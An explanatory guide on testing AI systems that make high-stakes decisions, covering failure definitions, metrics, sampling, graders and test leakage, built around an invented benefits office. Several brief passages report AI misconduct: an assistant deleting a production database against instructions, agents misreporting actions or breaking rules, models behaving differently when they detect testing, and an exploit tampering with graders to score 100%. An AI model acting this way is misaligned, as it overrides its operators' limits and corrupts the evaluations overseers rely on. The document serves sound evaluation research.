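# Metrics, sample sizes and thresholds for testing AI systems that make high-stakes decisions

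## What must be defined before a deployed AI system can be tested

Testing an AI system means giving it cases whose correct outcome the tester already knows, counting how often it reaches that outcome, and judging whether that is often enough for the work the system will do. Testing matters most where a wrong decision harms someone's finances, health or legal rights, as it can when a system approves insurance claims, issues refunds for a shop or sorts hospital patients by urgency. Many such systems combine a large language model, which is a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text, with instructions, databases and software tools through which it can act. An organisation that wants to rely on such a system must define exactly what it is testing before it can decide what to measure, how much to test and what result is good enough.

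### An invented benefits office

A supplier's report that its system is "95% accurate" gives the buyer little information, as an invented example shows. A benefits office uses an AI system to decide 40,000 applications a year. Of these, 36,000 (90%) come from eligible people and should be approved, and the other 4,000 should be refused. The system reads the form, looks up the applicant's record and gives a decision.

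The system can make two ordinary errors. A wrong refusal turns away someone entitled to the benefit, and a wrong approval pays someone who is not. The system can also disclose another person's record to the applicant, which is much worse. The office treats that as a serious failure, meaning an outcome so harmful that the office counts it separately and never averages it with ordinary errors.

At 95% accuracy, the invented office would make 2,000 wrong decisions a year. It would turn down one in every 18 eligible applications if all of these were wrong refusals, or approve half of the ineligible ones if all were wrong approvals. The supplier's accuracy figure is consistent with either case and doesn't cover disclosed records.

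### The four parts of a testable claim

Reliability engineers, who study how and how often machines fail, have long dealt with such claims. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) apply their methods to AI and conclude that a reliability claim has meaning only with a failure definition, an operational envelope (the conditions under which the system should work) and documented evidence. To meet those requirements, an organisation has to define four things: the exact system, the unit being counted, the operating conditions and what counts as failure.

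A claim about an AI system has to name the model version, the instructions, the tools, the data sources and the settings, because the system is more than the model. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves a superseded procedure. The language model presents it as current, and a technician who follows it makes the wrong repair, although no single component seems to have broken. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the developer of the Claude models, makes the same point about agents, which are AI systems that take actions through tools. Testing an agent means testing the model together with its harness, the software that feeds it instructions, runs its tool calls and returns the results. The evidence covers only the configuration tested, so a later change to any part of it can call for new tests.

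The same behaviour gives different percentages depending on the unit the tester counts. If a conversation needs three decisions, and a system gets each one right 95% of the time independently of the others, it gets the whole conversation right only about 86% of the time (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95). The figure changes again if the tester counts people and some of them return several times.

Pan and colleagues analysed "disengagements", occasions on which a driverless test car left autonomous mode, for four companies on California's public roads between December 2017 and November 2019. Waymo had the most disengagements of the four, with 224, while Zoox had 58. But Waymo also had the lowest rate, at 0.083 per 1,000 miles, about a seventh of Zoox's 0.593.

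Operating conditions are the users, inputs, tools and rules under which the organisation means the system to work. Pan and colleagues also recommend recording how far the organisation expects those conditions to drift and whether it expects people to try to deceive the system. A test result does not automatically apply to conditions other than those tested. For example, if the invented office tested only neatly typed forms, it would learn little about how the system handles scanned handwriting. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from a network of government AI evaluators in nine countries and the European Union, advises testers to match real use as closely as is practical, including the style of interaction and the complexity of the tasks. The guidance covers automated tests of models, but much of it also applies to agents. Published tests seldom match one organisation's conditions,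 so *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sets out a method for building a test around an organisation's own objectives.

Finally, the definition of failure must cover both wrong outcomes and unacceptable ways of reaching a right one, such as an unauthorised action or a breach of privacy. The invented office's system might correctly approve an eligible applicant but show her a neighbour's file in the process. The definition must also say how to count a case that the system refers to a person because its confidence is too low. Pan and colleagues count a justified referral as reliable behaviour, but an office short of staff may want to track the staff time it takes. A convenient definition can miss important failures. For example, counting disengagements leaves out dangerous driving that nobody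 interrupted.

NAAIMES recommends that evaluators state what they are measuring, including its scope and exclusions, before they develop or run the test. The order matters because someone who has seen the results can usually define failure in a way that makes those results look acceptable.

### Scenarios, runs and the true rate

A scenario is one test case, made up of a starting situation, a request and a rule for judging the outcome. A run is one attempt by the system at one scenario, and a tester can run the same scenario many times. Anthropic calls a scenario a task and a run a trial. A grader is the program, person or other language model that judges a run correct or incorrect.

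The grader should judge the system by the outcome it produced. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent may tell the customer that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database. The rule for judging can also be wrong. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used a well-known set of 50 simulated airline customer-service tasks. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of them, including wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. When Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues kept only the other 26, the measured accuracy of the same agents rose significantly because the test no longer marked some correct behaviour as failure.

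Even with a perfect grader, a single run is weak evidence, because the same system may pass a scenario today and fail it tomorrow. Each run of scenario *i* is like tossing a weighted coin that lands on "correct" with probability pᵢ. For example, p might be 0.999 for a simple application from a pensioner with a single income, and 0.6 for one from a self-employed applicant with three part-year jobs (both figures are invented).

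The true rate is the average of pᵢ over all the cases that would arise under the operating conditions, with common kinds of case counting more than rare ones. Nobody can observe it, so a test can only estimate it. The estimated rate, also called the pass rate, is the share of test runs that came out correct. It can differ from the true rate by chance because of which scenarios were included in the test and because the result of each run is itself partly random.

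How much uncertainty a tester must allow for depends on the claim. NIST's *New Report* (2026), which summarises *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), separates accuracy on the fixed set of questions in a test from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Accuracy on the wider population is more uncertain, because a different sample of questions would have given a different score. Two models can differ clearly on the fixed set while the evidence is too weak to say that they differ in general. An organisation about to deploy a system nearly always needs to know its accuracy on the wider population, because the system will be used on cases that were not in the test.

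### Why identical input can give different outcomes

Language models produce text in small units called tokens, each a word or part of one. At every step the model gives each possible token a score, the software turns the scores into probabilities, and it then picks one token, usually by a random draw. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy customer-support agent with four possible next moves: look up the order (score 2.5), escalate the case (1.35), ask a clarifying question (1.0) or deny the request (−1.0). The conversion formula is

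pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T),

where zᵢ is the score of option *i* and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters the choice. At T = 1 the probabilities are 63.7%, 20.2%, 14.2% and 1.9%, so the same customer with the same request would meet a denial in about one run in fifty. At T = 0.5 the chance of denial drops to about 0.1%, and at T = 2 it rises to about 8%. Each chosen token then becomes part of the text from which the model computes the next one, so a single different draw can lead to a different tool call and a different result for the customer.

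Setting the temperature to zero normally makes the software take the highest-scoring token every time. This removes the random draw, but outputs still vary. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, 2025) traces the variation to the way servers process many customers' requests together in batches. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition affects the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. The size of a batch depends on how busy the server is, and it can change the order of the additions. The resulting tiny difference can reverse the ranking of two tokens with nearly equal scores.

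Thinking Machines sent one model the same request, for a text about the physicist Richard Feynman, 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". After the researchers rewrote the calculation so that batch size no longer affected it, all 1,000 texts were identical. In a separate trial, the faster of their two repeatable versions took 42 seconds to do work that the ordinary software did in 26. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) reports that other researchers have found such variation in final answers and generated code as well as in wording.

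Some models do not let testers set the temperature. Reasoning models, which generate a long chain of intermediate text before they answer, commonly run at whatever temperature their provider has chosen. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports that OpenAI's interface rejects a request that sets a temperature for such a model, but the same request is accepted when sent through the intermediary OpenRouter, so a tester could easily be misled into thinking the setting had taken effect.

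Variation also comes from outside the model. The sources Hydari and Iqbal list include changed search results, retries after a timeout, updated databases and the clock. A tester can hold many of these constant by replaying recorded tool responses. This makes runs comparable, but the resulting estimate leaves out variation that real applicants will face.

How much results vary between repeated runs differs a good deal between systems. *MemCode* (2026) reports six runs of a 1,540-question test at temperature zero, in which the best and worst totals differed by only 13 questions, or 0.84 percentage points. More than 13 answers may have changed, since some changes can cancel out in the totals. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), five hosted models that pick the better of two answers each judged 50 pairs twice. Four repeated every choice and the fifth repeated 96% of them. Most of the underlying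 probabilities still moved slightly, which matters for any system that acts only when the probability is above a cut-off.

Agents that take many steps appear less consistent. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models five times on each task, at temperature zero where the model allowed it, and found that agents that could solve a task often failed on another run. In a long task, an early difference has more steps in which to grow. *M-GATE* (2026) adds that the variation left at temperature zero occurs in the few items where two options are nearly tied. An average over mostly easy cases will therefore understate the variation on hard ones, and an organisation has to measure it on its own system and cases.

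### Accuracy, consistency and severity

Two systems can share a true rate of 95% and treat people differently. Suppose that the invented benefits office's system always decides 95% of applications correctly (p = 1) and always decides the rest incorrectly (p = 0). It will get the same 2,000 applications wrong however often the applicants resubmit them. An out-of-date income limit in its instructions could produce that pattern. If instead p = 0.95 for every application, two people in identical circumstances can get opposite decisions, and someone who resubmits the same form after a wrong decision will usually get the right one.

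A test that runs each scenario once cannot distinguish these systems, since both will score around 95%. Repeated runs can, and pass^k, the probability that all *k* runs of a scenario succeed, measures the difference. Real models show milder versions of both patterns. NIST reports that a group of models averaged roughly 83% on two sets of questions, one about simple tables and one about whether arguments are logically valid. The models tended to give consistent results when a table question was repeated, and their results varied more from question to question. They were less consistent when a question about an argument was repeated.

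A more capable model is not necessarily more consistent. Rabanser and colleagues split reliability into twelve metrics and found that smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so.

Severity is separate from both. In one incident that Rabanser and colleagues cite, an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database, the live data a business runs on, despite instructions forbidding it. A pass rate counts this as one failed run, the same as a badly formatted date. For this reason, Rabanser and colleagues keep their safety score out of the overall reliability average. In the invented benefits office, 20 applicants a year could each see a stranger's record, and counting all 20 decisions as wrong would lower the office's accuracy by only 0.05 percentage points.

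## Choosing a small set of outcome metrics

A single pass rate hides differences in consistency and in the kind and severity of errors, so an organisation needs several outcome metrics, which measure what the system brought about rather than how its answer reads. Testers can compute dozens of these from the same records, but it is harder to choose the few that should determine whether the system goes into use.

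### From harms to countable events

The organisation can start by listing every outcome the system can bring about, whom it benefits and whom it harms. In the invented benefits office, a correct approval gives a household money it is entitled to. A wrong refusal leaves an entitled household without that money, perhaps for months while it appeals. A wrong approval costs public money, and the recipient may later have to pay it back. Disclosing a record harms a person who may have no open application. Referring a case to staff avoids some of these errors but takes staff time and delays the applicant.

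Each harm then has to be defined as an event that two people reading the same record would count the same way. "Refused, although the applicant met the rules in force on the day of the application" meets this test, but "unfair treatment" is too vague. The event also needs a denominator. Only eligible people can suffer a wrong refusal, so the office should divide wrong refusals by the number of eligible applications, not by all applications.

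For each candidate metric, the organisation should next ask what result would change its decision to deploy. If no plausible result would, engineers may still want the number, but it should play no part in the decision. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) tested three language models as customer-service agents for an airline and a shop, and all three scored perfectly on tone and on protecting personal data. The invented office could drop the tone metric, because it would not hold back an accurate system over a slightly brusque letter. It should keep the metric for protecting personal data even if every system it tests scores perfectly, because one failure could stop the release.

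The last step is to remove serious failures from the ordinary error rates and count them separately. The invented office then has five metrics.

| Metric | Event counted | Divided by |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong-refusal rate | Refusal of an eligible applicant | Eligible applications |
| Wrong-approval rate | Approval of an ineligible applicant | Ineligible applications |
| Serious-failure rate | Disclosure of another person's record | All applications |
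| Consistency | Same decision each time the system runs the same application | Applications run more than once |
| Referral rate | Passing an application to a member of staff | All applications |

The office should also report the first two rates for each group the system might treat differently. Suppose the invented office tests a system on 9,000 eligible applications, 900 of them from self-employed people, and the system wrongly refuses 90 people, 45 of them self-employed. The overall wrong-refusal rate is 1%, but it is 5% for the self-employed and about 0.6% for everyone else. The office has to name the groups before it tests, partly because each group needs enough scenarios. These rates will miss some unequal treatment. Cao and colleagues warn that an agent may demand extra verification from certain users, which burdens them even when the final decision is right.

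This procedure is one way to carry out the first stages of NIST's draft method. Pan and colleagues summarise the method as stating objectives, building tests for the context, applying the measurements and questioning the resulting evidence.

### Why accuracy alone misleads

Suppose that the invented office compares three systems on 10,000 applications, of which 9,000 come from eligible people. One of them simply approves everyone.

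| | Approve everyone | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible, approved | 9,000 | 8,730 | 8,910 |
| Eligible, refused | 0 | 270 | 90 |
| Ineligible, refused | 0 | 900 | 720 |
| Ineligible, approved | 1,000 | 100 | 280 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 96.3% | 96.3% |
| Sensitivity | 100% | 97% | 99% |
| Specificity | 0% | 90% | 72% |
| Predictive value of an approval | 90% | 98.9% | 97.0% |
| Predictive value of a refusal | none made | 76.9% | 88.9% |

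Approving everyone is 90% accurate, even though it involves no checking. Systems B and C have the same accuracy but make different errors. Over the office's 40,000 applications a year, B would make 1,080 wrong refusals and 400 wrong approvals, while C would make 360 wrong refusals and 1,120 wrong approvals. Which system is better depends on how much harm each type of error does, and accuracy gives both types the same weight.

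The lower rows come from the same counts. Sensitivity is the share of eligible applicants the system approves, and specificity is the share of ineligible applicants it refuses. The wrong-refusal rate is therefore 100% minus sensitivity, and the wrong-approval rate is 100% minus specificity. Predictive value is the share of approvals that went to eligible people, or the share of refusals that went to ineligible people. The predictive value of a refusal may be the most useful figure in the table for staff who handle appeals, because it means that 23% of system B's refusal letters went to people who should have been approved.

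Predictive value and accuracy both depend on the mix of applicants. If *e* is the share who are eligible, then

accuracy = *e* × sensitivity + (1 − *e*) × specificity.

At *e* = 0.9, this gives an accuracy of 96.3% for both systems. If the share of eligible applicants fell to 50% and each system kept its sensitivity and specificity, B would be 93.5% accurate and C only 85.5%. The predictive value of B's refusals would rise from 77% to 97%. The two error rates stay the same when only the mix of applicants changes, so they are better figures to set requirements for. They can still change if the applications within either group become harder.

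Evidence from language models also supports keeping two error rates. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks, which are published sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Some of these measure whether a model declines harmful requests (refusal), and others measure whether it wrongly declines harmless ones (over-refusal). Models that did better on the first kind tended to do worse on the second. Predicting individual answers from a single underlying ability per model also worked less well for refusal and over-refusal together than for any other pair of concepts. These benchmarks concern dangerous requests, not benefit claims, but the same trade-off can arise wherever a system can become more or less cautious.

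### The case for measuring more

Five metrics leave out a lot. Rabanser and colleagues looked at how aviation, nuclear power, car manufacturing and process control judge their equipment, and found four recurring concerns. A system should behave the same way each time (consistency), cope with changed conditions (robustness), signal when it is likely to fail (predictability) and do limited harm when it does fail (safety). Their twelve metrics for AI agents measure these four qualities.

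| Dimension | Metric | What the tester measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Success or failure on repeated runs of a task |
| | Action mix | Types of action across runs |
| | Action order | Sequence of actions across runs |
| | Resources | Cost, time and tool calls across runs |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy with and without tool failures |
| | Environment | Accuracy before and after changes to data formats and tool interfaces |
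| | Wording | Accuracy on original and reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration | Gap between stated confidence and actual success rate |
| | Discrimination | Whether confidence is higher on successes than on failures |
| | Brier score | Squared gap between confidence and result |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks without a broken rule |
| | Harm severity | Seriousness of the violations that occur |

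They applied the metrics to 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They tested the models on GAIA, which has 165 tasks for a general assistant that browses the web and handles files, and on τ-bench, a customer-service simulation from which they used only the 26 airline tasks without known errors. The researchers ran each original task five times. They also wrote five rewordings of each task, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, changed the format of the data and asked each agent how confident it was after it had finished. They used a language model to judge whether the agent had broken any rules.

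Over those two years or so, overall reliability improved only slightly, and much less than accuracy did. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Agents tended to choose the same types of action from one run to the next but in a different order, and their use of computing resources varied widely, especially on GAIA. Most coped well with failing tools and changed formats, but some had trouble when the researchers only rephrased the request. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse. The newest models also broke fewer rules, and incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation across all of them. Models that reason at length before answering were generally more reliable than others, but their advantage in reliability was smaller than their advantage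 in accuracy.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that even a highly capable model needs separate reliability metrics unless it is perfectly accurate. A model that always fails the same identifiable tasks, they argue, is much easier to deploy safely than one whose failures shift between tasks. Their findings support this, but they come from two benchmarks with a single set of supporting software for each, and an organisation's own system could have a different reliability profile.

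Setting a requirement for all twelve metrics takes more testing, because reworded tasks, injected faults and changed formats each need further runs. It also makes an organisation more likely to reject a good system by chance. If a satisfactory system had a 5% chance of failing each requirement, and the results were independent, it would fail at least one of twelve requirements 46% of the time, compared with 23% for five. Some of the metrics may also not matter to a given organisation. For example, Rabanser and colleagues accept that varying the order of actions can be harmless or even useful, and they suggest leaving out the metric that measures it in those cases.

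The invented office can get most of the benefit of the longer list without adding requirements. It can test scenarios in which databases fail or forms are reworded, so that weak robustness raises the error rates or lowers consistency. Calibration and discrimination matter to the office mainly because they determine which cases the system refers to staff. The office can also record the order of actions and the cost of each run to help engineers find faults, without using either to decide whether to release the system.

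### One score or separate minimums

Rabanser and colleagues also calculate an overall score, the unweighted average of the scores for consistency, robustness and predictability. They leave safety out of the average and treat it as a separate hard constraint, because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% would otherwise look excellent.

However, their safety score is itself an average. It equals 1 minus the probability of a violation multiplied by its average severity, where a low-severity violation counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a high one as 1. An agent that commits a low-severity violation in 4% of tasks scores 0.99, the same as one that commits a high-severity violation in 1% of tasks. Most organisations would not regard those two agents as equally safe, so the invented office should count disclosed records directly rather than rely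 on any score that blends frequency with severity.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) goes further and rejects composite scores. The working draft, whose lead author is a former acting head of the US national bank regulator, proposes a standard document in which a bank states what an agent may do, under what conditions and with what evidence. The bank sets minimum acceptable results, called floors, before testing begins, and reports each metric separately. If the agent fails a safety floor, the bank cannot issue the document, however well the agent performs on average.

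The main argument for floors is that any average lets a good result on one metric make up for a bad result on another. Suppose the invented office gave equal weight to consistency and to the share of applications without a disclosure. A system could then gain one percentage point of consistency, disclose records in 400 more applications a year and keep the same score. The office would have accepted that exchange by choosing equal weights, although nobody there would knowingly agree to it.

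Composite scores can help to rank many candidates or to draw attention quickly to a problem. Rabanser and colleagues needed one to plot the progress of 15 models over time, but they still advise practitioners to look at the individual metrics that matter for their own application. Desai and colleagues mention the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborn babies and which combines five distinct signs that need not rise and fall together. Separate requirements are easier to defend when deciding whether to deploy a system, because the organisation has to say openly which failures it will not trade for better performance elsewhere. But they are rigid, since a system that narrowly misses one minimum fails even if it is outstanding on the rest. The draft is also a proposal without results from banks that have used it. It excludes fairness, so a bank that adopted it would still have to report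 error rates by group separately.

### Checking what the system changed

The quality of an outcome metric depends on how well the outcome is checked. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) introduces Thinkingbox, a test environment that shows how to check outcomes in detail. It contains 507 invented tasks in retail, travel, car insurance and two kinds of internal staff support. In each run, an agent talks to a simulated customer or employee and uses software tools to read and change a database. Every run starts from a fresh copy of the same database, so one attempt cannot affect the next.

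When the conversation ends, a program compares the final database with the one a correct resolution would have produced. It first compares a short fingerprint of each database, and if these differ, it lists the records and fields that do not match. The agent may reach the right result by any route, but it fails if a required change is missing, a value is wrong, or it has changed anything it should have left alone, such as another customer's order. Thirty tasks also have a rule about the agent's final message, and in those the run passes only if both the database and the message are right.

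Li and colleagues then applied three weaker, more superficial tests to 79,853 failed runs by 12 models to see how many of the failures these tests would have missed.

| What the failed run looked like | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|
| Ended normally with a final message | 85% |
| Also made at least one change through a tool | 81% |
| Also showed no error in the last tool response | 67% |

Someone who checked only for a clean ending, an attempted change and no visible error at the end would therefore have mistaken two thirds of the failures for completed work. Comparing the databases revealed a wrong value in 78% of the failed runs, a missing change in 25% and an unintended extra change in 43%. A run could have more than one of these faults.

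The invented office could build the same kind of check. After each test run, a program would confirm that the application has the right status, that the payment is correct and that no other applicant's record has changed. But if the system read a neighbour's file and described it to the applicant, the database would not change, so this check would miss the office's most serious failure. To catch it, the office would also have to inspect the messages the system sent and the log of records it opened. Li and colleagues acknowledge a related gap: in 477 of their 507 tasks, the verdict does not depend on what the agent told the user. An agent could therefore process a refund correctly, tell the customer that it had refused the request and still pass.

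### When the process also matters

Process checks look at the steps an agent took as well as the result. Cao and colleagues used four of them on τ-bench. They compared what the agent told the user with the data it had retrieved, what it said about the policy with the written policy, its actions with the policy, and the actions it claimed to have taken with those it took. They also checked whether it had followed the user's wishes and answered the user's questions. They called a run a corrupt success if it reached the right final state but failed any of these checks.

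Between 27% and 78% of the successes that τ-bench reported were corrupt, depending on the model and the type of task. When corrupt successes were counted as failures, the share of tasks that a model passed in all four runs fell from 18–58% to 2–24%, and the ranking of the models changed. These figures depend heavily on the grader, GPT-5, which was also one of the three models under test. The researchers read 131 cases by hand and found distinct patterns of error for each model, but they also found contradictions in the benchmark's scoring. The results are good evidence that checking only the final state misses misconduct, but weaker evidence of how much it misses.

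A strict process check can also count breaches that harm nobody. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) describes a tool that checks agents' recorded runs against their instructions. In 48 of 58 runs that scored perfectly on a later version of τ-bench, an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, broke at least one procedural rule. One frequent violation was writing to the user and calling a tool in the same message, which often made no difference to the result. If the invented office counted every such breach as a failure, it might reject a system that decides applications well.

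Under the procedure for choosing metrics, the office can separate the two kinds of breach by asking whether the same step would cause harm in another case. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an airline agent that skips an identity check because the caller has already supplied a booking reference. The caller was the real customer, so nothing went wrong, but a stranger who guessed a reference could get into the account in the same way. In the benefits office, the serious-failure count would include opening an unrelated person's file, even if the system never mentioned its contents, but not looking up two permitted records in the wrong order.

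### When suppliers optimise for the metrics

When buyers use a metric to decide whether to buy a product, its supplier has a reason to improve the number in the easiest way. Rabanser and colleagues warn that developers who optimise reliability scores without fixing the underlying failures could create a false sense of security.

Some of this risk disappears if each metric detects failures that the others miss. The invented system that approves everyone has a wrong-refusal rate of zero, refers nobody and is perfectly consistent. Only its wrong-approval rate, which is 100%, shows that it is useless. A system that refers every application makes no wrong decisions of its own, and only its referral rate shows the problem. A system can easily score well on any one of the five metrics, but it is much harder to score well on all of them without deciding applications well.

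A balanced set of metrics does not help if the supplier has seen the test. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, describe how models can score well on a published benchmark because its questions, or very similar ones, were in their training data, even when developers act in good faith. Other researchers found that models did significantly worse on new questions of the same type as those in GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. Bean and colleagues recommend holding some test items back, and Hsu and colleagues propose a hidden set of scenarios that changes over time for comparisons between institutions. The invented office should keep its scenarios from the supplier and replace any that become known. No test removes the problem entirely, which is one reason Rabanser and colleagues want human oversight and monitoring to continue alongside testing.

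### When a metric does not measure what it names

Even an honestly run test can measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports claims about the quality the test is meant to measure. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading research conferences between 2018 and 2024. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were contested, as is common for terms such as "harmlessness". Only 53% gave any evidence that the benchmark was valid, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Reviewers agreed only moderately on the 46 papers that two of them assessed, so the exact percentages are less certain than the overall pattern.

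Desai and colleagues examined the same problem by comparing models' scores across benchmarks. If two benchmarks measure the same quality, they should rank models in a similar order. Benchmarks for reasoning or knowledge generally did, but safety benchmarks with the same label often disagreed. Model rankings on BBQ, a well-known test of social bias, were closer to those on reasoning benchmarks than to those on other bias benchmarks. In a typical BBQ question, a man and a woman often go to the gym together, and the model is asked which of them is strong. The right answer is that there is not enough information to tell. A model might choose the man because it is biased or because it reasons badly. BBQ's accuracy score is often the only measure of bias that companies publish when they release a model, so a buyer could easily mistake better reasoning for less bias. Desai and colleagues caution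 that weak agreement does not prove a benchmark faulty, because a word like "bias" may cover several things.

Metrics that count specific events are less prone to this problem, since "refused although eligible" leaves less room for interpretation than "fair" or "safe", but they can still have it. If the invented office took its correct answers from past staff decisions, its wrong-refusal rate would measure disagreement with staff, even in cases where the staff were wrong. If its program marked a correct approval as a failure because the date was in an unexpected format, the rate would partly measure formatting.

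Bean and colleagues recommend an error analysis, in which testers read the failures and check whether they reflect the quality being measured or something else. The office can do this for every wrong refusal in its test. It can also compare its results with evidence from another source, as Desai and colleagues did across benchmarks. Once the system is in use, the office can compare them with refusals that applicants overturn on appeal. If appeals reveal many more wrong refusals than the test predicted, the office has reason to doubt its metric or its scenarios. A low number of successful appeals is weaker evidence that they are sound, because many people who are wrongly refused never appeal.

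## Drawing and grading the test scenarios

Even a well-chosen metric gives a misleading result if the test scenarios differ from the cases the system will handle, or if the grader marks outcomes wrongly. Adding more scenarios drawn and graded in the same way makes the estimate more precise but corrects neither error.

### Drawing scenarios in proportion to real use

Software reliability engineers use an operational profile to describe how people use a program. Musa (1999) defines it as the complete set of functions the program performs, each with its probability of occurring. In his example of a telephone system, answered voice calls without a pager make up 18% of use, unanswered ones 17% and faxes 15%.

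For the invented benefits office, the profile would give the share of applications that come from pensioners, self-employed people and so on, and the share that arrive typed or handwritten. The office can match its profile without writing it down, by drawing scenarios at random from last year's applications. Each kind of application will then appear in the test about as often as it did last year, so the pass rate estimates the true rate directly, provided this year's applications resemble last year's.

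Someone who knows where a system is weak will find more faults in 50 hand-picked hard applications than in 50 random ones. But if the system fails 20 of those 50, the office can't estimate how many of its 40,000 applications the system would get wrong, because it doesn't know how many real applications each chosen one represents. Husain and Shankar (2026), in *How many examples do I need for an eval?*, advise developers to read at least 100 varied records of real sessions to discover how a system fails, and then to build a set of important and previously failed cases to rerun after each change. The office should keep such a set, but report its results separately from the estimated error rate.

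The mix of cases can matter more than the choice of system. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) cites an evaluation in which GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. If 90% of a user's questions resembled the first set and the rest resembled the second, the model's overall rate would be about 87%. If only 10% resembled the first set, it would be about 59%. *Application of Software Reliability Modeling to Product Quality and Test Process* (1990) describes a large industrial system whose reliability in a beta test differed from what its engineers expected, and attributes the difference to the operational profile, which is how often each kind of use occurs. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) concludes that test cases must match the statistical proportions of the area of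 use as well as cover it.

Past records are an imperfect guide to those proportions. *Reliability is a user-specific property* notes that the records may include few cases from important groups, that privacy rules limit their use and that recorded feedback may be selective. A new service has no records at all. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) used the sizes of published datasets as a stand-in, which allows a fair comparison of methods but is weak evidence about any real service. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) handles a short usage log by allowing for uncertainty in the proportions. An organisation can do a simple version of this by calculating its overall rate under several plausible mixes. If the system is good enough under all of them, the organisation doesn't need to know the exact mix.

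### Sampling small groups separately

A purely random sample contains few cases from small groups. If the invented office draws 1,000 applications at random, only about 100 will come from ineligible people. System B wrongly approves 10% of ineligible applicants, but in a sample this small the office could easily measure a rate as low as 5% or as high as 16% by chance.

Stratified sampling avoids this. The office divides the applications into groups, called strata, and draws at random from each. With 500 eligible and 500 ineligible applications, the measured wrong-approval rate would usually fall between about 7% and 13%.

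The office must then combine the groups correctly. System B would typically decide 485 of the 500 eligible applications correctly and 450 of the 500 ineligible ones. Adding these gives 935 out of 1,000, or 93.5%, which is too low because ineligible people make up half of the test but only a tenth of real applicants. Reweighting multiplies each group's rate by its real share:

0.9 × 97% + 0.1 × 90% = 96.3%.

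Equal groups give a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points on overall accuracy, slightly wider than the margin of about 1.2 from a random sample of the same size. The office should accept the wider margin because it set separate requirements for the two error rates.

The office does not know who was eligible until experts have checked, so it can sort past applications by the original staff decision, draw some from each group, and have experts establish the right answer for each one drawn. It then weights each one by the number of past applications it represents. If staff approved 36,000 applications and refused 4,000, and the office draws 500 of each, each approved application drawn counts as 72 and each refused one as 8.

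The same method works for any group that needs its own error rate, such as self-employed applicants. *More Agents, More Reliable?* recommends grouping cases by features that predict difficulty, such as the type of task and the evidence available. Reweighting cannot make up for a kind of case missing from the sample.

### Invented scenarios and test awareness

An organisation can write synthetic (invented) scenarios when a group is too rare, or its records too sensitive, to supply enough real cases. This lets the writer decide the correct answer first, for example by setting an income just above the limit and then writing a form around it. Rabanser and colleagues recommend tests that generate fresh variants of each task, partly because these make it harder for an agent to find the answers online.

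Whoever writes the scenarios decides how difficult they are. A language model asked for 500 applications from self-employed people may produce 500 tidy, complete forms, while real applicants leave boxes blank and contradict themselves. The invented office can check for this by running real and synthetic applications from the same group through the system. If the error rates clearly differ, it should use the synthetic applications only to look for faults.

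Models can also sometimes detect that they are being tested, and may then behave more carefully than they would with a real applicant. Round sums, placeholder names and empty case histories are obvious clues, so the office should remove them.

### Keeping the test out of training and tuning

Published tests can leak widely into models' training data, as OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) shows. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems taken from public software projects. OpenAI had one model question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each problem for up to 15 turns. Each of the three could reproduce details of the problem text or the original programmer's fix for some problems. The Google model did so for one problem given only its identification number. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the test and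 now favours privately written problems.

An organisation can also leak its own test to its engineers. If the invented office's engineers read the failed scenarios and adjust the system's instructions until it passes them, the pass rate on those scenarios will rise even if the system has improved on nothing else. The office therefore needs a development set, which engineers may study, and a held-out set, which they see only after the release decision. If the engineers then use failures on the held-out set to repair the system, the office should draw a new held-out set for the next attempt.

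Past applications bring another risk because the invented system looks up the applicant's record, which now contains the original decision. A system that simply copied that decision would appear to perform very well. The office has to restore each record to its state on the day of the application.

The agent also must not be able to tamper with the grading. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) cites an exploit that scored 100% on three programming benchmarks without solving any problems. The official graders ran their tests in an environment that the agent could modify, and relied on the output.

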